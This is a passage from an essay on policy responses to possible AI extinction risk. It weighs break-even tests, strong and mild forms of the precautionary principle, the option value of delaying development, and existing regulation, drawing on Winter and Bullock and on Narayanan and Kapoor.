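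This works only if the 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. If it means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 1%, removing it would save about 80,000 lives in expectation. And if the total risk is 0.01%, nobody can lower it by 0.1 percentage points. Even so, the institute would easily pass a break-even test. At $10 million a life, it would justify a budget of $10 million by lowering the risk by about one in eight billion. A test that easy to pass doesn't help much in choosing between projects, and it raises the worry about fanaticism again. A donor most needs to know whether the institute's research will lower the risk at all.

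### Precaution

Many people's instinct is to avoid a danger before settling how large it is. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This mild form of the precautionary principle rules out one excuse for delay but does not specify how much to spend.

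Under a much stronger form of the principle, a government bans any activity that might endanger the public until the people who want to do it prove that it is safe. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, object that this would rule out every revolutionary technology, and that regulation can do more harm than the danger it targets. For example, they blame heavy regulation for making nuclear power too expensive to replace dirtier fuels, and think the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. Applied strictly, the principle would also require proof that a ban is safe, which nobody could provide.

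One could argue that extinction is an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary cost. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, in which case forgoing it risks an equally large loss. Banning AI research in democracies might also leave it to authoritarian states. These are good reasons to reject a rule based only on the danger from AI. But they don't show that the risks of developing AI and forgoing it are equal, and deciding which is larger again requires judging the probabilities.

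Winter and Bullock's rule of thumb is that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. They allow exceptions, since they also think governments obviously should not let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. The average effect of past inventions is weak evidence about an invention that people suspect is unusually dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to precaution in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but want stronger reasons for a measure that restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens companies that are not the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages, because it feared criminals would hide their communications.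 Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

That essay is about people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It mainly recommends strengthening the systems that attackers would target, which makes sense when people can recover from an attack and learn from it. No one could recover from extinction, but some of the same measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could also make it less likely.

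### Keeping options open

Because extinction is irreversible and a delay usually isn't, people have a reason to wait that an ordinary expected-value calculation can miss. Suppose a new technology would bring a gain of 100 units if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it turns out to be deadly. If the choice is now or never, going ahead has a positive expected value whenever the chance of disaster is below 9.1%.

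Now suppose people can wait five years. They would lose a tenth of the benefit, but by then tests will have shown for certain whether the technology is deadly. With a 5% chance of disaster, going ahead now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 units. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, because people will use the technology only if it is safe. Going ahead now is better only if the chance of disaster is below about 1%. Economists call the extra value of being able to decide later, with better information, option value.

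The value of the delay comes entirely from what people learn during it. If they learn nothing in the five years and then go ahead anyway, they have lost a tenth of the benefit and face the same danger. A pause in AI development would therefore be worth much more if researchers used it to find out whether they could control the systems. The probability also still matters in this example, because a government with a range from 0.01% to 5% would not know whether the risk was above or below the 1% threshold.

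Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock argue that regulators tend to stay on the path they first choose, so a bad law passed early may last for decades. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well later, by hiring experts, creating flexible legal powers and collecting information from AI companies. Building this capacity takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger before starting may be too late.

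Winter and Bullock's proposal needs much less agreement than a ban does. People who put the risk at 0.01% and people who put it at 5% could both support it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several similar measures. But Winter and Bullock still rely on a probability, because they assume a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years. Their plan also assumes that danger will become visible while there is still time to respond. If it doesn't, the option to regulate later is worth little, so someone who fears a sudden catastrophe has reason to want restrictions now.

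### What governments have done

Governments have acted against such dangers before without agreeing on a probability. They built the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons although nobody could say how likely those weapons were to end humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor stress in their 2026 essay that this took decades of diplomacy, continuing inspections and even military confrontation. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, both of which are hard to make, so inspectors can look for them. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the main techniques are widely known.

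According to Winter and Bullock, California and New York have passed laws that require the developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. A company can obey such a law whatever it thinks the probability of extinction is, and regulators can judge the policies it publishes.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains similar requirements and invokes the precautionary principle. The EU's version of the principle includes a cost-benefit analysis, in which officials compare the consequences of regulating with those of failing to regulate. To do this, they need some idea of whether the danger is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a million, but they do not have to agree on an exact probability.
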